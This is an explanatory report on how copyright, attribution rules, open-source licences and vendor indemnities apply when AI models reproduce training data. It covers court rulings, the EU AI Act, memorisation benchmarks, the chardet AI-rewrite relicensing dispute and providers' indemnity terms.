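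On December 4, 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, revived the case by two votes to one. Judge Richard Wesley wrote for the majority that OpenAI's alleged method of removing the CMI itself involved making unauthorised copies of the articles, a traditional copyright injury that was enough for standing (Faisal, 2026, *US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI*). Raw Story (2026), reporting on its own case, identifies the method as text extraction, in which software pulls the words of an article out of a web page. The publishers can now amend their complaint.

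Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented because the publishers would have suffered the same harm if the bylines had stayed on. His objection is fair, since the injury the majority found comes from the copying, and a company could extract an article's text with its byline intact. The majority left "for another day" whether losing the CMI is an injury in its own right.

The Ninth Circuit found that the programmers had standing because of what Copilot might output, while the Second Circuit found that the publishers had standing because of what OpenAI allegedly did before training. Neither court has held that an AI company violated section 1202(b).

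Claims about inputs also continue elsewhere in New York. In *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Stein (2025) ruled in December on OpenAI's motion to dismiss parts of a suit by the media company Ziff Davis. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, a lawyer's commentary on the ruling, reports that a claim of intentional CMI removal was strong enough to proceed.

Even a complete victory for the publishers would not give users a match notice. OpenAI might have to keep CMI such as bylines and copyright notices in its training data, and a model could then learn who wrote what. But the model could still reproduce a paragraph from the middle of an article without naming the author.

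### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes copyright duties on developers ("providers") of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including how they identify and respect rightsholders' opt-outs from the exception for text and data mining. Article 53(1)(d) requires them to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

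Both duties apply to open-weight models as well as commercial ones. They have covered new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market. The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026, and can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The training data summary follows a template from the Commission. For text collected from the web, a developer lists the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10 per cent. If the GPL project was on GitHub, its authors might find `github.com` in the list, but they could not tell from that whether the developer had used their project. A novelist whose book was in a pirated collection might learn more, but only if the developer names the collection.

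Under the Act's preamble, the Commission's AI Office monitors whether developers have met their copyright duties, but it isn't supposed to go through the training data work by work. An author who suspects that a model has copied a particular function still has to pursue the matter under national copyright law.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act, covers outputs in Measure 1.4 of its copyright chapter. Signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". They also commit to terms that prohibit infringing uses, though for open-source models they need only alert users to the prohibition in the documentation. The measure applies whether the developer builds the model into its own product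 or supplies it to another company.

An output filter that silently deletes the twenty lines would fit this commitment well, as would training a model to memorize less. A match notice is less certain to fit, because naming the author doesn't make an infringing copy lawful. Someone who posts a whole novel online without permission infringes even if they name the novelist. But open-source licences permit copying on certain conditions, so a notice could prevent infringement by helping the user meet them. Measure 1.4 doesn't mention this possibility, and a developer can satisfy the measure without telling anyone that a match occurred.

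Under Measure 1.5, signatories must give rightsholders a contact point and a way to submit complaints. Authors can complain if they believe a developer has broken its commitments, and the developer must deal with the complaint within a reasonable time. But authors can only complain about a copy they know about, and the GPL authors usually wouldn't know.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Mistral were among the companies that signed the Code in 2025. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so neither made a commitment under Measure 1.4. Both companies still have to comply with Article 53 and show the Commission how they do so. Meta's Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced large parts of *Harry Potter*, although both models came out before the Code existed.

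### Labels for AI-generated content

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to individual outputs. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and, in some cases, AI-generated text that they publish on matters of public interest.

The mark is meant to stop people from mistaking machine-made content for something a person wrote, photographed or recorded, so it contains no information about the works that the content resembles. It could even mislead readers of text reproduced from training data, because it labels a human author's words as a machine's.

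California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large providers to embed information in each AI-generated image, video and audio file, including the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. This shows that a law can require origin information for every output, but the origin here is the AI system. A near-exact copy of a photograph from the training data would carry the name of the image generator, not the photographer. The developer can add the generator's name without searching for anything, whereas finding the photographer requires comparing the output with existing works.

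### Training data laws and pending bills

California's main law on training data is AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and made available to Californians. Developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets they used on their websites. The summary covers a dozen points, including:

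- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the types of data and their approximate quantity
- whether the data includes copyrighted material
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- when the developer collected it

The law counts some fine-tuning as a substantial modification, so a company that adapts another developer's model may have to publish a summary too. But that summary would describe the data the company added, which may not include the memorized books that fine-tuning can cause the model to reproduce.

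AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Even so, xAI sued in December 2025 to block it, arguing that it forces developers to disclose trade secrets. If a requirement to describe datasets in general terms provokes a lawsuit, developers would probably fight much harder against a duty to identify individual works.

Several bills in the US Congress would require more detail about training, and one would apply to some of the information attached to outputs:

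- The CLEAR Act, which senators introduced in February 2026, would make developers file a notice with the Copyright Office about the copyrighted works they used before releasing a model.
- The TRAIN Act would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work obtain a subpoena for its training records.
- The COPIED Act would require developers of generative tools to let users attach information about a file's origin, and would forbid people to remove it.

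Of these, the TRAIN Act would probably help the GPL authors most. A regurgitated function would give them good reason to believe the developer had trained on their code, and they could then find out without first filing an infringement suit. They would still have to come across the output themselves. The COPIED Act deals with information about how someone made a file, so it would not require a developer to search for matching works either.

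In 2025, the UK House of Lords tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill to give AI developers transparency duties about the works they collect and use for training. The government resisted the amendments, and the final Act required only reports on copyright and AI. The main report, published in March 2026, proposed no duty to name the source of an output.

The European Parliament went further that same month, in a non-binding resolution calling on developers to list each protected work they use. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would make outputs more useful as evidence. If there were signs that a developer probably used a work, which could include a matching output, a court would presume that it did, and the developer would have to prove otherwise. This would give developers a reason to keep good records, but also to prevent any matching output from appearing.

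None of these measures would require a company to tell the programmer that the twenty lines match a GPL project.

### The right to be named as author

Most countries have joined the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Its Article 6*bis* gives authors the right "to claim authorship of the work", even after selling the copyright. This is a moral right, which protects the author's personal connection to the work rather than the income from it. A publisher that owns a novel's copyright can decide who may print it, but in a country with a strong right of attribution, it can't simply leave off the novelist's name.

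Countries have put the treaty into practice very differently:

- In France, the right to credit lasts forever, and authors can't sign it away. Authors of software have weaker moral rights than other authors, but they keep this one.
- In Germany, authors can decide whether a work carries their name and what form the credit takes. The law protects computer programs as literary works.
- In the UK, authors must assert the right before they can rely on it, which explains the familiar sentence about it at the front of British books. The right does not apply to computer programs.
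- In the United States, a federal right of attribution covers only certain works of visual art, such as paintings, sculptures and signed photographs in editions of 200 or fewer.

The GPL authors might therefore have a claim to credit in Paris or Berlin, but not in London. In the United States, they would have to rely on their licence. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the US Supreme Court also refused to let trademark law provide a right to credit. It held that a company could sell its own edited version of an old television series, whose copyright had expired, without crediting the original makers. The EFF's worry about indirectly creating an attribution right therefore has some precedent.

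Where the right exists, it comes closer to requiring a match notice than anything in the AI Act does. If a chatbot presents a song's lyrics to the public, the songwriter can in principle insist on a credit next to them. A general list of training data would not satisfy that right. The songwriter also doesn't have to show that anybody removed a name, the point on which the GitHub programmers lost.

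This right is hard to apply to a model's output, however. The output has to reproduce a protected part of the work, so a short or commonplace match would not count. In some countries, the right applies only when someone publishes the work or makes it available to the public, and a single answer in a programmer's editor may not qualify. The Munich court's finding that Suno communicated songs to the public through its outputs suggests that courts may take a broad view of what counts as making a work public. But GEMA won its cases on economic rights such as reproduction, so those cases did not establish a right to be named in an AI's answer.

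The law also assumes that whoever publishes a work knows whose it is. A newspaper that prints a photograph normally has the photographer's details. A company whose model produces a function of code from its weights doesn't know who wrote it unless the company runs a search, and the search may find the function in forty projects. A court could order the company to credit a songwriter after a lawsuit about a particular song, but a general duty to credit every author correctly from the first output would be much harder to comply with.

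Naming the wrong source can also cause harm. British law gives people a right not to have a work falsely attributed to them, and a company that names sources automatically could face complaints like GEMA's unsuccessful one about altered lyrics. A match notice avoids some of this risk if it states that the output resembles a file without saying who wrote it.

The table compares the main rules now in force.

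| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it require a match notice? |
|---|---|---|
| US section 1202(b) | Anyone who removes CMI, or knowingly distributes copies without it after its removal | No. In the Ninth Circuit, generating a copy that never had CMI is not removal |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(c) | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | No, only a copyright policy |
| Code of Practice, Measure 1.4 | Developers that signed the copyright chapter | No, only safeguards against infringing copies and a ban on infringing uses |
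| AI Act, Article 53(1)(d) | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market | No, only a training data summary |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Developers and deployers of generative systems | No, only marks or labels for AI-generated content |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative systems available to Californians | No, only a summary of datasets |
| California SB 942 | Large providers of image, video and audio generators | No, only details of the AI system |
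| Moral right of attribution | Anyone who publishes a protected work, where national law gives the right | Not as such, but the publisher must credit the author |

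## What do open-source licences require when generated code matches licensed code?

The GPL requires anyone who distributes code that matches GPL-licensed code to keep the authors' copyright notices, and most other open-source licences have a similar condition. These conditions are written for people who know they have copied code. A programmer who got the code from an assistant may not know, and no statute requires anyone to tell them where it came from.

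### The conditions

Most conditions in open-source licences apply only to redistribution, so a programmer who just runs the matching code on their own computer doesn't have to meet them.

| Licence | What someone who redistributes the code must do |
|---|---|
| MIT | Include the copyright notice and the licence text |
| BSD (three-clause version) | Include the copyright notice, conditions and disclaimer, and not use the authors' names to promote the product |
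| Apache 2.0 | Include the licence and existing notices, and state which files they changed |
| GPL | Include the licence and notices, state any changes, put the whole derivative work under the GPL, and provide its source code |

MIT, BSD and Apache 2.0 are permissive licences, which let a company use the code in a closed-source product, but the GPL does not allow this. The AGPL, a variant of the GPL, also covers modified programs that people use over a network. The weaker LGPL lets closed-source programs use a library, but modified versions of the library must stay under the LGPL.

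### Jacobsen v. Katzer

People who give software away lose no sales when someone removes their names from it, so suing for breach of contract may bring them very little. A copyright claim is stronger, partly because a court can order the copying to stop. Whether they have such a claim depends on how the court reads the licence. If permission to copy is conditional on keeping the notice that names them, copying without it can be infringement. If keeping the notice is only a promise, someone who drops it still had permission to copy.

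The leading American case concerned DecoderPro, free software for programming the chips in model locomotives, which came from a project run by Robert Jacobsen. Matthew Katzer's company sold a rival product containing DecoderPro files without the authors' names, the copyright notices or the description of changes that the licence required. The trial court treated these terms as promises. In 2008 the Federal Circuit, an appeals court, held that they were conditions, because the licence gave permission "provided that" the user met them, and California law usually reads those words as a condition. The court added that open-source authors benefit from credit even when nobody pays for the software, because credit brings users and improvements to their projects. Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 in a 2010 settlement.

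The BSD, Apache and GPL licences also use the words "provided that", and the MIT licence grants permission "subject to" its conditions. The case is still the usual starting point, although the Federal Circuit mainly hears patent appeals and its views on copyright don't bind other courts.

### If the function is under the GPL

Suppose the programmer's employer is about to sell a product that contains the twenty lines. The licence matters only if those lines include something copyright protects, since nobody needs permission to copy material it doesn't protect.

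An American court would probably disregard the loop that tries each date format and moves on after an error, because most Python programmers would write something similar. Under *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), courts set aside elements dictated by efficiency or outside requirements before they compare two programs. That leaves the choice of formats, the arrangement of the other lines and the odd comment, which may or may not be enough for copyright protection. Taylor Wessing (2026) warns companies that even short snippets can trigger licence duties if they are creative enough.

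For the licence's requirements to apply, somebody also has to distribute the function. The employer does this when it sells the product, but not if it only runs the function on its own servers. The company behind the assistant may have distributed it first, by sending the programmer a copy without the notice or the licence. Whether that counts as distribution is unsettled, and the contract claims left in *Doe v. GitHub* may not resolve it.

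To comply, the employer would have to restore the notices, put the whole program under the GPL and give customers the source code. Hardly any company would do that for twenty lines. The usual remedies for a violation are damages and an order to stop distributing the code, and including GPL code does not automatically make a product open source. In practice, the employer would write a replacement and release an update. Version 3 of the GPL makes this easier than version 2 does, because it lets first-time violators keep their rights if they fix the problem within 30 days of hearing from the copyright holder.

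American law doesn't require infringers to know that they are infringing, so a programmer who was never told about the match can still be liable. Ignorance mainly affects the damages. Where authors can claim statutory damages, a court can award as little as $200 per work against someone who had no reason to suspect a problem, and up to $150,000 per work against someone who infringed wilfully. An employer that ignored a match notice could not claim that it had no reason to suspect a problem, and would risk a finding of wilful infringement. Companies therefore have a reason to act on match notices, but the added risk also gives them a reason to leave the notices turned off.

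### If the function is under the MIT licence

The answers about protection and distribution are the same under the MIT licence, but compliance takes only a few minutes. The employer adds the authors' copyright line and the licence text, which is under 200 words, to the product's acknowledgements, and can keep its own source secret. It may not need to add the notice at all, because the condition covers only copies and "substantial portions" of the software. Twenty lines are a substantial portion of a fifty-line library, but perhaps not of a large project.

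If nobody tells the programmer about the match, the employer can break the MIT licence as easily as the GPL, even though complying with the MIT licence would have taken almost no effort. A match notice is likely to help MIT authors more than GPL authors, because the employer would probably credit the MIT authors but remove the GPL authors' function from the product, which respects their terms without giving them credit.

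### How often models reproduce licensed code

*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the first benchmark of whether models name the right licence for code they copy. Its developers needed a way to recognise copying without seeing a commercial model's training data, so they tested WizardCoder, whose training data is public. They had it complete 10,000 functions from that data and 10,000 it had not seen. A few of its completions of unseen functions were almost identical to the originals, so similar text alone was not enough to show copying.

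The final standard, called striking similarity, is stricter. The original function must have more than ten lines and several branches. The output must score above 0.6 on at least one of three measures of text similarity, where 1 is identical, and repeat at least one comment exactly. Twenty-four functions from the training data met this standard, and no unseen functions did. The comment rule makes false alarms unlikely, but it also misses any copy whose comments the model dropped or reworded.

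Xu and colleagues then had 14 models complete 4,187 Python functions from widely reused files with a licence at the top. Whenever an output was strikingly similar to the original, they asked the model for the original's licence. The table shows results for five of the models.

| Model | Strikingly similar outputs | Right licence, permissive code | Right licence, copyleft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codestral 22B | 91 (2.17%) | 77% of 87 | 0 of 4 |
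| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 (2.01%) | 71% of 79 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-4o | 47 (1.12%) | 85% of 41 | 0 of 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41 (0.98%) | 62% of 39 | 0 of 2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 37 (0.88%) | 0% of 36 | 0 of 1 |

A model that always answered "Apache 2.0" would probably have scored about as well as GPT-4o's 85 per cent, because Apache 2.0 covers 84 per cent of the permissively licensed functions in the benchmark. The prompts also included comments from the top of the file, where licences usually appear. If those comments still contained the licence text, the test was easier than ordinary use.

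Across all 14 models, just 25 strikingly similar outputs came from copyleft code, and the models gave the right licence for only two. Copyleft functions made up 27 per cent of the benchmark but only 6 per cent of the matches, probably in part because some developers leave copyleft code out of their training data, as StarCoder's did. Most of the matches in this test therefore called for a notice, which is easy to add if the programmer knows it is needed.

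Matches become more common when the model is given code from the same project. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to write 7,347 Java functions from popular copyleft projects, five times each. They compared the answers with the originals using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that measures how much of two programs consists of the same runs of tokens. When GPT-4 had only a function's first line and description, 1.48 per cent of the functions had an average similarity above 70 per cent. When it also had the rest of the class (the block of code containing the function), the share rose to 9.73 per cent.

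Colombo and colleagues worry that copies could accumulate, because each one a programmer accepts gives the model more of the original to continue. That is plausible, but the 9.73 per cent applies to someone who already has all of a copyleft class except one function. Many such people will be working on the original project and can use the missing function lawfully. The main example of copying is also weak. Colombo and colleagues point out that GPT-4's code prints the same messages as the original solution to a well-known exercise on the website HackerRank, but the exercise requires the message "Too chaotic", so any correct solution would print it.

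These studies tested single functions, whereas coding agents now write whole projects. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on written specifications based on 186 public GitHub projects. Each model worked as an agent from an empty folder with no internet access, so any copying had to come from memory. Ding and colleagues split the agents' code into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and counted how many also appeared in the original project.

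| Model | Highest overlap with an original | Projects above 50% | Projects above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |

Common code can't explain the highest scores, because all the models worked from the same specifications and eight of the 13 never went above 50 per cent. It could explain some matches, since twelve tokens is only about a line of code and some lines are the same in every program. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 show that a newer model can reproduce far more than an older one from the same company.

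Ding and colleagues measured overlap but did not check licences. Still, if 98 per cent of an agent's code matched an MIT-licensed original, anyone who published that code without the required notice would probably break the licence. The risk is lower for new software, which has no original to match.

### What projects ask contributors to certify

Open-source projects also have to worry about receiving other people's code. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has every contributor sign the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). The contributor certifies one of three things:

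- they created the contribution, at least in part, and have the right to submit it under the project's licence
- it is based on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable licence
- they received it unchanged from someone who certified one of the above

The Linux kernel accepts AI-assisted code, but under its documentation page *AI Coding Assistants*, only a human may sign the Developer Certificate of Origin. That person must review all the generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's licence and take full responsibility for it. The licence check matters even for permissively licensed code, because the kernel uses version 2 of the GPL. The Free Software Foundation, which wrote the GPL, considers the permissive Apache 2.0 licence incompatible with that version.

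Linux 7.0 added a request to disclose AI use with an "Assisted-by" tag, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The tag originally named the tool and the model. In July 2026, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, replaced those names with "LLM", arguing that the names gave companies free advertising and maintainers little useful information. But Ding and colleagues' results suggest that the model's name is useful, since some models reproduce existing projects far more than others. Maintainers can't learn from either version of the tag whether the code matches anyone else's.

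QEMU, a program that emulates computer hardware, uses the same certificate but came to the opposite conclusion. In 2025 it adopted a policy of declining contributions it believes contain AI-generated code, on the grounds that contributors must understand the copyright and licence status of what they submit and can't do so for a model's output. The operating system NetBSD adopted a slightly softer rule in 2024. NetBSD presumes that such code is "tainted" and requires written approval from its core team.

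The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees hundreds of projects, published guidance in 2023 that falls between these positions. Contributors may submit AI-generated code if the tool's terms allow it and any third-party material in the output is used with permission and in compliance with its licence. They can be reasonably certain of meeting the second condition if they use a tool that reports matches or run a code scanner. The guidance also recommends a "Generated-by" note in the record of the change.

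Read literally, the DCO is hard to sign for someone who can't see the training data. The first option has no "to the best of my knowledge", so a contributor who chooses it vouches for a right they can't check. The second has those words but assumes that the contributor knows about the earlier work. QEMU's reading is therefore closer to the text. But people who write code by hand can't be certain either, because they sometimes unknowingly reproduce code they once read. If the certificate means only that the contributor honestly believes they have the right, a programmer who has searched for matches can reasonably sign it, while one who pastes in generated code without checking has very little basis for that belief.

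Apache's approach is the most practical because Apache tells contributors how to get the information they need. But it relies on match detection, which can miss code with renamed variables or code from projects missing from the index.

All these policies depend on contributors being honest about using AI. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that many agents leave no trace because they change code under the programmer's own name. The analyst firm RedMonk looked at about 24,000 changes to 15 important projects in the first half of 2026 and could attribute only dozens to a machine, which it considers almost certainly an undercount. Projects also disagree about whether to credit AI tools, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026).

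### The chardet dispute

In March 2026, Dan Blanchard, the maintainer of the popular Python library chardet, used an AI model to rewrite it and then changed its licence. Chardet detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim wrote it in 2006 and released it under the LGPL. Pilgrim left public internet life in 2011, and Blanchard has handled the library's releases since 2012.

Blanchard had long wanted a permissive licence for chardet, partly so that it could join Python's standard library. In 2021 he said this was impossible because chardet was based on LGPL code (Corbet, 2026, *The relicensing of chardet*). Version 7.0.0, which Blanchard described as a ground-up rewrite, was written by Anthropic's Claude and released under the MIT licence.

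Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to change the licence. He argued that modified LGPL code must stay under the LGPL, and that this was not a "clean room" rewrite because Blanchard knew the old code well. In a clean room rewrite, one team studies the original program and writes a specification, and a second team that has never seen the original writes new code from the specification. In *Altai*, the court found that a program rewritten this way did not infringe.

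Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to produce independent code. He said he had started in an empty repository without access to the old source, told Claude not to base anything on GPL or LGPL code, and reviewed every part of the result. He also ran JPlag, which found a maximum similarity of 1.29 per cent between the new version and the previous one.

The rewrite may not have been fully independent. The programmer Simon Willison noticed that Claude looked at the LGPL source at one point. Corbet adds that Claude's training data surely included every earlier version of chardet, so starting with an empty repository could not keep the old code out of the model. Low similarity also doesn't rule out a derivative work. A translation of chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, would look quite unlike the original, but most people would still call it a derivative.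 Chardet's own history supports this. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, describes the original chardet as a port of a library from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and Blanchard's 2021 comment assumed that the port had inherited Mozilla's licence.

Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of the LGPL, nevertheless saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use that licence. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said that, as far as he knew, nobody had identified any copyrightable expression from the earlier versions in the new one. This is the strongest argument on Blanchard's side, because infringement requires copied expression. A programmer who has read a library can lawfully write a competing one. Unless someone finds old expression in the new code, Pilgrim's objection shows only that copying was possible.

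ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that Blanchard's mistake was to publish the rewrite under the same name and in the same repository. A new name would have avoided much of the anger, but would not have changed whether the code was a derivative work.

Chardet's score of 1.29 per cent is weaker evidence of independence than it appears. In *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting*, Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents each rewrite six copyleft Python projects from the ground up three times, with access to the original code throughout. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25 per cent on JPlag, and 34 of those also passed tests of whether they behaved like the original. Twenty-two of the rewrites scored no higher than some pairs of unrelated projects. The lowest score was 1.8 per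 cent, slightly above chardet's.

The scores also varied a lot between runs. Three identical runs with Claude on one project scored 48.2, 2.2 and 38.7 per cent. For every combination of agent and project, at least one of the three runs scored below 25 per cent. A maintainer could therefore run an agent a few times and publish only the lowest score. There is no evidence that Blanchard did this, but a reader can't rule it out from a single score.

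Moumoula and colleagues looked for better signs of copying, such as the outside libraries a program uses and its distinctive constants. The rewrites shared far more of these with the originals than unrelated projects did, but so did versions that one of the researchers wrote from a specification without copying the originals, which shared about as many as the rewrites. Any face-swapping program, for example, will probably use the same image libraries. The study made only one such comparison per project, so it can't rule out a better signal.

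These agents had the source, while Blanchard says that his started without it. The closest evidence for his case comes from Ding and colleagues, whose agents had neither the source nor internet access. For some projects, most of the code they wrote still matched the original. Starting an agent in an empty folder therefore doesn't guarantee that its code is independent. Chardet's low JPlag score makes copying on that scale very unlikely, but JPlag could miss looser borrowing of structure.

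Moumoula and colleagues conclude that records of how an agent worked are better evidence than the finished code. Prompts, logs and workspace contents can show whether the agent opened the original, as they apparently did for chardet. They can't show what the model memorised from training, and Moumoula and colleagues think anyone who claims to have used an AI clean room should admit this.

If an AI rewrite can free chardet from the LGPL, the same argument could free a rewrite of a company's secret source code, such as that of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, from the company's copyright. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source, and AI rewrites appeared on GitHub within two days. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), Anthropic's takedown notices reached direct copies, but the rewrites remained on platforms outside American jurisdiction.

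## Who pays if a customer is sued over a reproduced work?

If the GPL authors find their function in a product that the programmer's employer sells, they can sue the employer even if nobody there knew where the code came from. The employer may be able to pass the cost to the code assistant's provider. Several large AI providers give their business customers an indemnity, a contractual promise to cover legal costs and damages if a third party sues. These promises usually cover an employer that kept the filters on and never learned of the match, but not one that received a match notice and shipped the function anyway.

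### How a claim works

The procedure in the OpenAI services agreement of May 2025 is typical. Once the authors make a claim, the employer must promptly notify OpenAI in writing and cooperate with the defence. OpenAI chooses the lawyers, has sole control of the case, and pays what the employer owes the authors in damages and costs. The employer can also hire its own lawyers at its own expense.

OpenAI can settle without the employer's consent only if the employer is left with no liability, loses no rights and makes no admission. This could matter when open-source authors sue, because they often care more about credit or source code than about money. OpenAI could offer them a payment, but it couldn't promise, without the employer's consent, that the employer would publish its product's source code.

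The authors' claim is about an output, and not every indemnity covers outputs. One that covers only training would not help the employer. In 2023, Google Cloud announced two separate indemnities. One covers claims that Google infringed copyright by using a work as training data, and the other covers claims about content that a customer generates.

OpenAI's 2025 services agreement indemnifies customers against claims that its services infringe, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, extend this to outputs. The agreement's indemnity clause doesn't mention training data, which OpenAI's older *Business Terms* expressly included, but a claim about training would probably still count as a claim about the services.

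### What the providers promise

The table compares four sets of terms. Azure OpenAI is Microsoft's service for companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models.

| Provider and date | Who gets the output indemnity | Does it also cover training? | Must filters stay on? | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, revised August 2026 | Business customers of paid Copilot products and Azure OpenAI | Yes, if the claim is that the product itself infringes | Yes, and some customers must add further safeguards | Depends on the customer's main agreement |
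| GitHub, March 2026 | Copilot Business and Enterprise customers | Depends on the main agreement | Customers must block matches or comply with the licences cited | No separate dollar limit since 2023 |
| Google Cloud, April 2026 | Paying customers of listed products, including Gemini for Google Cloud | Yes | Yes, and customers must not disregard citations | Depends on the main agreement |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | API, ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare customers | Yes, if the claim is that the services infringe | Yes, and customers must not ignore citations | None |

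Microsoft calls its promise the Customer Copyright Commitment. According to Microsoft (2024), it will defend customers who used the product's guardrails and pay any resulting judgment or settlement. The Microsoft Product Terms set five conditions:

- the customer did not disable or evade the filters and other safety systems
- the customer did not use the output in a way that it "knows, or should know" is likely to infringe
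- the customer had the right to use its input, including any data it used to customise the model
- the claim is not about trademarks
- if the customer can configure the product's safety systems, it used all the safeguards that Microsoft requires

Microsoft reworded the last condition in August 2026. According to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), the condition applies even to customers who keep the default settings. Microsoft lists the safeguards on a separate web page, so it can change them without changing the Product Terms. Customers generally have six months to adopt a new safeguard.

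Besides losing its protection, an employer that breaks a condition might have to pay for Microsoft's defence if the GPL authors sued Microsoft as well. Under Microsoft's terms, outputs are the customer's own data, and the customer's main agreement can require it to defend Microsoft against intellectual property claims. The Commitment suspends that duty only while the customer meets the conditions. OpenAI's 2025 agreement carries a similar risk, because customers indemnify OpenAI against claims related to their content, which appears to include outputs.

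The contract for GitHub Copilot depends on who sold the subscription. According to GitHub's *Customer Terms*, GitHub's agreement applies to companies that buy directly, and Microsoft's agreement applies to those that buy through Microsoft. On March 5, 2026, GitHub introduced new terms for its AI products, and it says these include its earlier commitments. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) records that Microsoft removed its own Copilot section in June because it was no longer necessary.

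Under GitHub's earlier terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Third Party Claims Defense Applies to Copilot*, the defence of claims covers Copilot's suggestions only if the customer's main agreement already provides for that defence.

Google's promise applies only to products on a published list. The list, last modified on April 22, includes Gemini for Google Cloud and generally available versions of several models, among them Gemini and the image generator Imagen (Google Cloud, 2026). A company that builds on a preview version can't assume it has the same protection.

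Adobe, Amazon and Anthropic have made similar promises. Adobe said in June 2023 that it would indemnify users of its image generator Firefly, according to *Microsoft commits to cover copyright violation costs for GenAI services*. Anthropic extended its commercial terms to cover outputs at the start of 2024. Around the same time, the NZ Herald reported that Amazon's indemnity covered customised versions of its Titan models unless the customisation had caused the infringement.

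Amazon's exception could matter a great deal, because fine-tuning can lead a model to reproduce memorized text unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on Virginia Woolf's out-of-copyright novels, and the model then reproduces text by Margaret Atwood. The company had the right to use Woolf's novels, so it would meet Microsoft's condition about input. But under Amazon's early 2024 terms, it could lose its protection because the fine-tuning led the model to reproduce Atwood's text.

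### Common exclusions

Most of these promises leave out people who don't pay. At its launch in 2023, Microsoft's commitment covered only paid commercial products and excluded free, consumer and custom-built ones. Google's clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* excludes free tiers and use paid for with credits. OpenAI's output indemnity excludes beta services and doesn't mention individual ChatGPT accounts or ChatGPT Business, a separate plan for organisations. A student or hobby programmer, who could least afford a lawsuit, will therefore often have no indemnity.

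Customers also lose protection if they turn off the filters or try to get around them. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all exclude customers who knew or should have known that an output was likely to infringe. Someone who types the first five lines of the GPL function to make the model produce the rest would also have trouble under this exclusion, because they know whose code they are asking for.

OpenAI's version is especially hard on deployers because it takes into account what the customer's end users knew or should have known, and whether they ignored or disabled a safety feature. A company that offers a code assistant to thousands of programmers could lose its protection for an output because one of them recognised the code and used it anyway.

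OpenAI also excludes outputs that someone has modified or "used in combination with products or services" from another company. This is a serious problem for code because a generated function is of little use until a programmer combines it with other code. Read literally, the exclusion would remove most of the protection for code a customer ships.

A customer could argue that the exclusion applies only if the combination causes the infringement. OpenAI's main agreement limits its exclusion for combinations in this way, but the output clause doesn't contain the same words.

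Microsoft's terms are easier for a software company to work under. Its basic promise to defend customers covers a product that is unmodified and "not combined with anything else", according to Law Insider's *Common use of By Microsoft Clause in Contracts*. But its Copyright Commitment expressly covers a customer's distribution of outputs, and it rules out modifications only if the customer knows or should know that they are likely to infringe. The more natural reading is that the employer can edit a suggestion and build it into its product. Microsoft could argue that the basic promise's limits also apply to outputs, since it describes the Commitment's five conditions as "additional".

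Google's indemnity does not cover use of an output after the copyright owner or its agent has notified the customer of an infringement claim. The employer would have to remove the GPL function soon after the authors' first letter, even if it thought their claim was weak.

### Extra requirements on Azure

Companies that build products on Azure OpenAI have the most to do. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires them to instruct the model to avoid copyright infringement. For text and code, but not images, they must also use a filter against attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. They must test their product for outputs that reproduce other people's work and deal with any "significant ongoing reproduction" they find.

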